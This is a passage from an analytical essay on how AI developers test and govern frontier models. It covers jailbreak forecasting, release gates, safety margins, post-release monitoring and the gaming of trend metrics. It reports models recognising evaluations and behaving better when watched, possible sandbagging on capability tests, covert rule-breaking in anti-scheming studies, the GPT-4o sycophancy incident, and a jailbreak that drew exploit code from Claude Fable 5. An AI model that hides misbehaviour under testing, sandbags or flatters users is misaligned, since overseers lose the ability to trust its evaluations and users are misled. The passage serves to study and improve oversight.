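| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

A developer that sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. According to the forecast, however, a set of 100,000 requests might include one that produces a harmful answer when someone sends it about 60 times.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability that the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

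In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team collected whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the most effective request would work more than half the time.

Many requests that are each unlikely to work can together be as dangerous as one that is very likely to work. If 100,000 people each send a request with a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

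Developers could use these forecasts as trend metrics or as gates. Tracking the forecast from one model to the next would show changes long before failures appeared in ordinary tests. A gate would need a wide safety margin. If the limit for the most effective request were a one-in-1,000 chance of failure and a typical error were a factor of 50, the forecast should be no higher than about one in 50,000.

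The method has other limits. The researchers forecast at most about 1,000 times beyond the size of their tests, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. Their simulated attackers didn't learn from failed attempts, as real ones do. The test and forecast requests also came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works for kinds of attack nobody has thought of. It is better suited to estimating how far a known weakness will spread than to discovering new ones.

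### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but a model that detects the test may behave differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing. More capable models may well do better.

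In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert behaviour less likely. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

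A model's ability to recognise tests can distort both a verdict and a trend. Suppose three successive models each behave harmfully 4% of the time in ordinary use, but never when they recognise a test. The developer's limit for harmful behaviour is 1%.

| Model | Tests it recognises | Measured rate | Gate at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 4% | fail |
| Second | 50% | 2% | fail |
| Third | 90% | 0.4% | pass |

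The third model passes the gate and the trend shows a tenfold improvement, but no model is safer than the others. Reusing the same test makes these results more misleading if a familiar test is easier to recognise.

If the developer knew that the third model recognised 90% of the tests, it could divide 0.4% by the remaining 10% and recover the true rate of 4%. But the result is very sensitive to errors in the recognition figure. If the developer wrongly believed the model recognised 95% of the tests, it would calculate a rate of 8%. Developers often look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

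The rule of three also gives a looser bound when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model passes all 10,000 tests but recognises 90% of them, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 1,000 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound then rises from 300 failures a day to 3,000.

A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. The developer would then wrongly place it below a capability threshold and not apply the safeguards that the threshold triggers. Even perfect tests of those safeguards would not prevent this false pass, because the error occurs in the capability test.

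A test can also produce a false fail, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may do things it would refuse to do in ordinary use. Testers had told the Claude models that broke into real companies' systems that they were in a simulation, so the break-ins don't show that the models would have attacked those companies knowingly.

A developer can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real work and by checking whether the model behaves differently when testers make the test more or less obvious. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of obvious tests and 2% of realistic ones, the second figure is the better guide. A developer could also track the gap between the two rates. A growing gap would be a reason to distrust the results, even if both rates were falling.

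### Who has to prove what

Tests are often inconclusive, so the result of a gate may depend on what the developer assumes by default. The developer can treat a model as safe until tests show that it is dangerous, or as dangerous until tests show that it is safe.

Suppose a developer tests 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous. The tests correctly classify half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones, and are inconclusive for the other 50.

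| Default | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Safe until shown dangerous | 10 | 0 |
| Dangerous until shown safe | 0 | 40 |

Passing every undecided model can produce only false passes, and failing every one can produce only false fails. If a fraction q of these models are dangerous, failing them all is better when a false pass does more than (1 − q)/q times as much harm as a false fail. That threshold is 4 times when q is 20% and 99 times when q is 1%.

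The laboratory trial would lead to opposite decisions under the two defaults. It found no significant increase in novices' success, so a developer that assumes models are safe could release them without further safeguards. A developer that assumes they are dangerous would cite the upper end of the interval and require safeguards. Anthropic took the second approach with Opus 4, before the trial began.

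The cautious default also gives developers a reason to pay for better trials, which is a strong argument for it. If a developer can assume safety, a trial with ten people in each group is convenient, because it will almost never show that a model is dangerous. If the developer has to demonstrate safety, a trial that weak leaves the restrictions in place.

An outside reviewer can apply the cautious default without proving that a model is dangerous. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, METR needed to show only that Anthropic's argument for a very low risk was inadequate.

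The strongest objection to the cautious default is that it could stop AI development for years, because a company in the uncertain zone would keep failing to prove its models safe. Rare harms make this harder. No practical number of tests can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion, so a developer that accepted only test results as proof might never release anything.

The seriousness of this objection depends on what happens to a model when tests don't settle whether it is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would cost society $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion a year. If there is an even chance that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of treating it as safe is $5 billion a year. A safeguard that removed most of this risk for $100 million a year would clearly be worthwhile. A pause that cost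 $20 billion a year would be much harder to justify on these figures.

Anthropic's experience fits this reasoning. It could apply the cautious default to ASL-3 because its early tests suggested that the classifiers would add only moderate computing costs and affect a narrow range of legitimate requests. The same default might have meant a pause at the next safety level, where Karnofsky saw no way to build the protections in time.

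The figures in the example are invented, and doubling either the probability or the damage would double the expected damage, which would strengthen the case for caution. A company bears all of its losses from a pause but only a small part of the harm from an attack, so it will tend to find the pause too expensive. That is a reason for someone other than the company to choose the default.

Limiting access is a middle course. After 10,000 clean tests, a release that allows 10,000 comparable uses a day could produce up to three failures a day, instead of 300. The developer could expand access as clean uses accumulate. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, the chance of a failure during each expansion is about 9% if it adds a tenth to the total number of uses so far, compared with 50% if it doubles the total. This is a sensible way to learn about failures that a developer can notice and repair,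 but not about whether a model will help someone start a pandemic.

A trend rule also needs a default assumption. If a developer assumed that uplift hadn't changed until a trial showed otherwise, a second laboratory trial would have to find 3.5-fold uplift before the rule stopped a model. If the developer had to show that uplift hadn't risen at all, almost no new model would pass, because the trial would be too imprecise. The developer could instead state in advance how large an increase it must rule out, but ruling out even a 50% increase would take a far larger trial. For now, the rule would therefore have to rely mainly on the computer-based tests, which measure something further from the harm.

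## How each approach handles capability changes after release

A test result describes a model with the tools and safeguards it had on the day of the test. People may keep using the model for years, and what they can do with it changes. A developer that relies on a gate has to allow for those changes before release, while one that relies on a trend metric has to notice them afterwards.

| What changes | Who causes it | How the developer finds out |
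|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | The developer | It plans the update itself |
| Users add tools, computing time or fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) | Users and other companies | By monitoring use, unless they run their own copy |
| Safeguards weaken as attackers learn | Attackers and researchers | From monitoring or an outside report |
| The surroundings change, for example because people start using the model for something new | Everyone else | By looking beyond the model |

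Only an update happens at a time the developer chooses, so it is the easiest of these changes to put through a gate.

### What users can add to a finished model

A historical estimate of what users can add comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that people apply after a model's initial training, such as giving it a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, or having it write many answers and submit the best one. To compare these techniques, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain:

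gain = C′/C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that scores as well without the technique. If a model with a browser scores as well as a model without one that was trained with five times as much computing power, the browser's gain is 5.

Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. For example, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train. In another case, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a fine-tuned copy picked the most promising. This had a gain of more than 26, but it made the model about 200 times as expensive to run.

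The extra training typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01%. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million. For a model at that price, those shares are $500,000 and $5,000, so many more people can afford to improve a model than to build one.

These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that made their own techniques look good. Many of the gains were also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Combining several techniques probably gives less than the product of their separate gains. Developers now apply many of these techniques before release, so those gains are no longer available afterward.

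More recent results show that the harness still matters a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

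| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize published all these scores on the same day, so they show how much a result depends on test conditions, not how much Astra improved over time. A developer that had tested Astra only with the standard harness and low effort would have recorded 17.5% for a model that could score almost 100%, which would have been a false pass with a gate at 50%.

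Changing the harness can also distort a trend. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard harness. In that comparison, Astra's score was about 13 times as high. With the same harness for both models, it was still about eight times as high.

Companies other than the developer can also improve a released model's performance by building better harnesses. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model a verified score of about 30%. NVIDIA later reported 100% for the same model inside its own agent system. The two results aren't directly comparable, because NVIDIA used only the public games, while ARC Prize's score came from games that it keeps private.

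The budget also matters. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI models $300 per problem. Epoch AI allowed one attempt per problem and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Across all attempts, including those outside the official test, it reportedly solved five. The higher count again reflects different conditions rather than growth in capability, but an attacker who badly wants one result won't stop at $300 or one attempt.

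Sometimes an ability goes unnoticed until a user finds it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open mathematical problem. Epoch then found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4 could solve it at least some of the time. So if someone discovers a dangerous ability in one model, other developers should re-test their own models.

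None of these results measures how fast a fixed model gains usable capability after release. A developer could measure this by re-testing an old model every few months with the best tools then available. This would produce a trend metric for a single model and help the developer decide how large a safety margin the next model needs.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and unintentionally made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

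OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch.

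| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | Didn't stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts at OpenAI | How the model behaved in conversation | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

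None of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and the expert testers didn't name it as a problem. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's misgivings justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update, mainly because trial users liked it, and later said that was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

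About three days after the rollout began, monitoring caught the fault that the gate had missed. It worked this quickly because the fault was visible in ordinary conversations and OpenAI still had the old version running on its own computers. If a model had given dangerous help only to a few skilled attackers, the problem would have been much harder to notice.

Before this episode, OpenAI had used its evaluations of problems such as hallucination and deception mostly as trend metrics to track overall progress, and they hadn't directly blocked launches. Afterward, the company promised to treat these problems, along with poor reliability and personality, as gates. It would stop a launch over them even if it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if users liked the model.

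OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Letting testers' impressions block a launch makes the gate harder for outsiders to check, but here they were a better guide than the scores.

OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. This change made the same rate of sycophancy more dangerous, because a sycophantic answer does little harm to someone who wants praise for a poem but can do a lot to someone who is thinking of stopping their medication.

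### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model but had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic released it that day only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on both.

Under the order, Anthropic had to stop foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

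Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that neither Anthropic's release gate nor its monitoring had caught. With the right prompts, they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government acted after learning of their report, although the industry had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should step in.

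Anthropic denies that the jailbreak was serious, on grounds of marginal risk. It reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had also objected that nobody had shown it a broad or universal jailbreak, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. The comparison with weaker models is a good reason to doubt that this jailbreak added much danger, but it comes from the company whose product was off the market. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce".

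Anthropic had built a safety margin into the filters by setting them to block many requests that were probably harmless. This way, an attacker who got slightly past the filters would still be some distance from the dangerous requests. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers got into this margin but no further.

The company still trained a new filter, which it says stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. If attackers keep finding new techniques and the developer widens the margin each time, the filter may stay equally safe but become steadily less useful. A developer should therefore track both how many attacks its filters stop and how many harmless requests they block.

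Anthropic has since proposed rating each jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak's rating can get worse even if the model and the filter stay the same. For example, if someone posts a technique online that only three specialists knew, almost anyone can use it. Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class, so the ratings could serve as a gate for models already on the market.

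### Safety margins and re-tests

A gate can allow for later gains in capability through its safety margin. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best available enhancements and still treating the result as a lower bound. They cite the safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task even if it succeeded only 10% of the time, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The pass mark is low because a model that rarely succeeds at a task when tested may succeed much more often with later tools.

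Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for re-tests every three months, in addition to those triggered by effective compute, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic later extended the interval to six months. The time limit was necessary because users can add tools to a finished model without increasing the computing power used to train it.

The longer the interval between tests, the larger the margin must be. Suppose the usable capability of a fixed model doubles every 12 months. If the developer re-tests after six months, the capability may have grown by a factor of 2^(6/12), or 1.41, so the margin must be at least that large. If the developer then needs two months to confirm the result and restrict access or strengthen the safeguards, the margin must cover eight months of growth, a factor of 2^(8/12), or 1.59.

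| Interval between tests | Margin with an instant response | Margin with a two-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 1.59 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 2.24 |

If the danger level is 100 on some scale, a developer that tests every six months and needs two months to respond should stop any model that scores above 63. With monthly tests, it could set the gate at 84. More frequent testing lets a developer release more capable models at the same level of safety. Once tests are monthly, however, most of the margin covers the response time, so testing even more often would help very little.

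These margins cover growth only. If the test might also underestimate the model's current ability by 25%, so that a measured 75 could really be 100, the developer should multiply 1.59 by 1.33. The total margin is then about 2.1, and the gate falls to about 47.

The calculation assumes steady growth, but new tools can arrive suddenly. If a harness published the day after a test raises the model's usable capability by 80%, a margin of 1.59 is too small from then on. A developer should therefore also re-test after events such as the release of a much better harness or a report that users have done something with the model that it failed to do in tests. The doubling time in the example is also invented. METR's doubling-time estimates compare new models with older ones, so a developer can't use them as the growth rate of a single model.

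### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) combines gates, re-tests and monitoring. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

A developer that signs the Code must set criteria for deciding whether each risk from a model is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based at least partly on capability, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also estimate when one of its future models will exceed the highest tier any of its models has reached, which makes forecasting a trend part of its gate.

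The developer may proceed only if the risks are acceptable with a safety margin. If they aren't, or soon won't be, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. These requirements also apply after release, so a model that has passed the gate can later fail it.

Between full assessments, the developer runs quicker tests at trigger points it chooses in advance. These can depend on time, training compute, the number of people with access, the computing power available to users, or what the model can connect to. The developer must also monitor the model after release and give some independent evaluators free access, including to a version with as few safeguards as possible.

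Under the Code, each model has a report that explains why its risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if there are reasonable grounds to think the explanation has been seriously undermined. The Code's examples cover all four kinds of change: further training, new tools or more computing power, safeguards that turn out to be weaker than expected, and new uses or incidents involving similar models.

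If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new report, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and connections haven't changed, if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month.

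One objection to fixed dates is that they make safety staff spend time on paperwork when nothing important has changed. The exceptions partly address this, but a developer has to check to know whether users have found new ways to improve a model's capabilities. A short re-test every six months would take less work than a full report and would still catch many of these improvements.

The Code lets developers choose their own tiers and trigger points, requires only that the safety margin be "appropriate", and gives them a "reasonable amount of time" to complete an update. With a six-month cycle and the growth rate in the earlier example, a developer that needs two months to respond should have a margin of at least 1.59, but another developer could call 1.1 appropriate. The Code would be stronger if developers had to justify their margins with a growth rate and a response time.

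### What monitoring adds, and how long it takes

Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as it did with GPT-4o. But it can only detect failures after they begin, and the delay can be long if they are rare.

Suppose a developer checks 10,000 random conversations a week and usually finds about four in which the model broke a safety rule. It uses the control limits from manufacturing, so it investigates any week with more than ten. Then attackers learn a new trick, and the true rate doubles to eight per 10,000. The chance of finding more than ten in any given week is only about 18%, so the developer will wait more than five weeks on average for an alarm. If the model has ten million conversations a week, that wait means more than 20,000 extra violations.

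Checking 100,000 conversations a week would make detection much faster. The usual count would be about 40 and the limit about 59, so a doubling to 80 would set off the alarm in the first week about 99% of the time. The delay therefore depends largely on how much the developer spends on monitoring. But even a week is too long if a single violation could help someone release a pathogen.

After the alarm, the developer has to find the cause and act. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can roll back or restrict the model, sometimes within a day. The safety performance indicators described earlier would show which claim in the safety case no longer holds.

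None of these responses works for a model with open weights, because the developer can't recall or monitor the copies that people have downloaded. Users can also remove the model's refusals with fine-tuning. The developer can still look for signs of misuse in public forums, code repositories and known malware. The findings may help defenders and inform the developer's next release.

An open-weight release therefore needs a gate with a much larger margin, because the developer can't withdraw the model if it fails a later re-test. If usable capability doubles every year, the margin must be a factor of eight for a model that people will use for three years, and 32 for five years. The growth would probably slow as people ran out of easy improvements, but the developer would have to show this before release.

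A developer can reduce the uncertainty by offering the model through its own service first and publishing the weights later. The Code lists such staged access as a possible safeguard. A year of monitored use would show which attacks work and how quickly new tools improve the model's capabilities. It wouldn't show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the developer would have to test that separately.

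### Two precedents from other industries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some updates before they are made. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a software change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

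For example, a company might sell software that detects tumours in chest scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on scans from new hospitals if each new version finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the company wants the software to detect broken ribs too, the company must submit a new application.

In its guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, the FDA also asks manufacturers to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes. OpenAI's process failed at this step with GPT-4o, since each change had looked good by itself. But a change control plan would have caught the problem only if it had included a test for sycophancy. Such a plan also covers only the manufacturer's own changes, so it would do little about new jailbreaks or better harnesses.

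Aviation has a closer equivalent to a gate that depends on monitoring. Under US rules, an airline must normally keep a twin-engine airliner within an hour's flight, on one engine, of a suitable airport. To go further, it needs an approval known as ETOPS, and it must then track how often its engines shut down in flight. If the average rate over the past 12 months exceeds a limit, the airline must look for common causes and report to the regulator within 30 days. The limits are generally stricter for longer distances.

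| Furthest flying time from an airport on one engine | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours that trigger a review |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 hours | More than 0.05 |
| Over 2 and up to 3 hours | More than 0.03 |
| Over 3 hours | More than 0.02 |

An airline with 20 twin-engine planes, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulates 160,000 engine-hours annually. Four engine shutdowns in a year would give it a rate of 0.025 per 1,000 engine-hours. That rate is acceptable for flights up to three hours from an airport but triggers a review if the airline flies further out. Unlike an error budget, the limit doesn't automatically stop anything, which is sensible because a small airline could exceed it after a single shutdown.

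The shutdown limit is lower for longer diversions, which keeps the chance that the second engine also fails during the diversion roughly constant. If failures are independent, that chance is about 10 in 100,000 for a two-hour diversion at 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and about 9 in 100,000 for a three-hour diversion at 0.03.

AI developers could apply this to agents that work without supervision. If a developer lets an agent that attempts one unauthorised action per 1,000 hours work alone for one hour, it should require a rate of one per 4,000 hours before letting the agent work alone for four. The developer could count attempts that its controls blocked, since these, like engine shutdowns, are warnings that usually do no harm. If the rate rose after an update or a change of harness, the developer would shorten the time again.

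The main difficulty is that airlines fly the same type of engine for decades, while developers may replace an AI model within months. A 12-month average would mix several models, and a new model would have no record. Aviation has sometimes faced the lack of a record too. In 1995, US regulators approved the Boeing 777 for flights up to three hours from an airport before it had carried any passengers, based on extra design work and testing. An AI developer could likewise give a new model some freedom based on tests, but would have to start with a shorter limit because its tests are a much weaker guide to how the model will behave in use.

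## Which approach is harder to game or abandon

Margins, re-tests and reviews help only if the developer keeps to them even when that becomes difficult. Supporters of gates think a rule written in advance is harder for a developer to abandon, while supporters of trend metrics think a developer will report bad results more honestly if they don't have drastic consequences. Anthropic has tried both, so its record offers some evidence on each claim.

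### Pressure on threshold decisions

Karnofsky recalls enormous pressure under Anthropic's gates to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. A finding that a model had crossed the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 threshold would have meant that Anthropic paused or slowed down alone. He thinks such a finding would have hurt the company badly and done the public little visible good, because the evidence would have been too weak to persuade anyone else to stop. He also says he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

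Karnofsky has a stake in both parts of this account. His claim that there was pressure supports his case for replacing the policy, and his claim that there were no bad calls protects his employer. Outsiders can't easily check the second claim, since a slightly generous reading of an ambiguous test looks much like an honest one. Anthropic did take the cautious option with Opus 4 in May 2025, but it had already put considerable effort into preparing the ASL-3 safeguards and could use them without a pause. The pressure to misread a result probably grows with the consequences of failing, so it is likely to be strongest at the gates for the most dangerous abilities.

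A developer under pressure to pass a gate can also change the gate. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The first version required a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold. In 2024 the company replaced this with more general requirements because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise figure. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

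The change of 14 May 2025 is the hardest to judge. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop, and later that month it applied the standard to Opus 4. It argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to share a jailbreak than to steal the weights, and that few employees could carry out such a theft anyway. This is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard days before it had to meet it, so it can't expect outsiders to take the argument on trust.

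Not every revision loosened the policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic also publishes a record of each change, so outsiders can tell that the gate's requirements changed.

### The dropped promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The policy always had an escape clause, which widened over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds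 without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

Version 3.0 removed the promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

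Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that the change reversed Anthropic's starting position. Under the old policy, the company started with strong protections and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. The starting position resembles a burden of proof, because it determines which protections apply when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which will often be the case.

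They objected that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so would now be less embarrassing. They said a pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report that finds the risk too high but defends the release won't cause the same alarm. They added that other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken them without adding any transparency in return. Some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was.

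Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic could have promised more. It could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They added that if the problem is that acting alone puts any company at too great a disadvantage, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

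Their final view was still more favourable than their first reaction. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the company hadn't lowered any existing protection. They valued the risk reports, especially for covering internal models, and thought the Roadmap made Anthropic's plans easier to judge. They also compared three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, and in its view lose its influence. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow.

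Critics who wanted Anthropic to keep the promise can reply that a commitment is most useful when it becomes inconvenient. If Anthropic had kept it until a real conflict arose, it would have had to announce that it was lowering its standards, name the threshold involved, and call for regulation. Dropping the promise in advance avoided that announcement. Karnofsky concedes that waiting wouldn't obviously have been wrong, but he thinks staff would have been working to two incompatible plans, and other companies would have learned that a developer can scrap its commitments as soon as they hurt.

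The critics also think a company that stopped alone might have shocked governments into acting. But Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate, Anthropic would have looked deluded, and companies not far behind would have treated its pause as an opportunity. He doesn't believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy.

In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down somewhat, although no threshold required it to. It delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the training delay proactive and not a response to a particular risk. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

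This is some evidence that a company can slow down alone without losing its investors, though six weeks is short and small-scale research continued. But the delay doesn't replace the promise. Anthropic will delay further if its safety and security improvements are insufficient in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), but it doesn't seem to have published a standard for what would be sufficient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would find this out in time.

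Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept its old promise if keeping it had required a large sacrifice. But it lost some trust by withdrawing the promise, whereas a company that says only that it would stop if necessary has no specific commitment to withdraw.

### Three ways to game a trend

Anthropic's choice of a worse misalignment rating in August 2026 somewhat supports the claim that trends encourage honesty. But a developer can still mislead people with a series of accurate figures, for example by changing the metric. Three successive models might give harmful answers to 2%, 3% and 4% of requests on the same test. If the developer then switches to a new test and the fourth model scores 2.5%, the chart seems to show an improvement. But the third model might have scored 1.8% on the new test, in which case the rate rose by more than a third.

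A developer can also game a trend metric by choosing a convenient baseline. In the earlier example of a filter that lasted 30 hours, the developer could truthfully report either a 50% improvement over the old filter against the same attackers or a 25% decline since last year.

The developer may also control the baseline. For example, Anthropic set a goal of finding more jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounties. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. A company that sets the prizes can affect how hard outsiders try, and Anthropic also judged the result, though there is no sign that it made the comparison easy.

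A developer can also accept a series of small increases in risk. For example, two rivals might each adopt the rule that a new model may be at most 10% riskier than the other's latest. The table compares this rule with one that limits every release to 10% above the starting risk level, which is set at 100.

| Releases so far | Limit is 10% above the rival's latest | Limit is 10% above the start |
|---|---|---|
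| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 110 |
| 5 | 161 | 110 |
| 10 | 259 | 110 |

After ten alternating releases, the risk is about 2.6 times the starting level (1.1¹⁰). Neither company has broken its rule, because no release added more than 10% to the existing risk.

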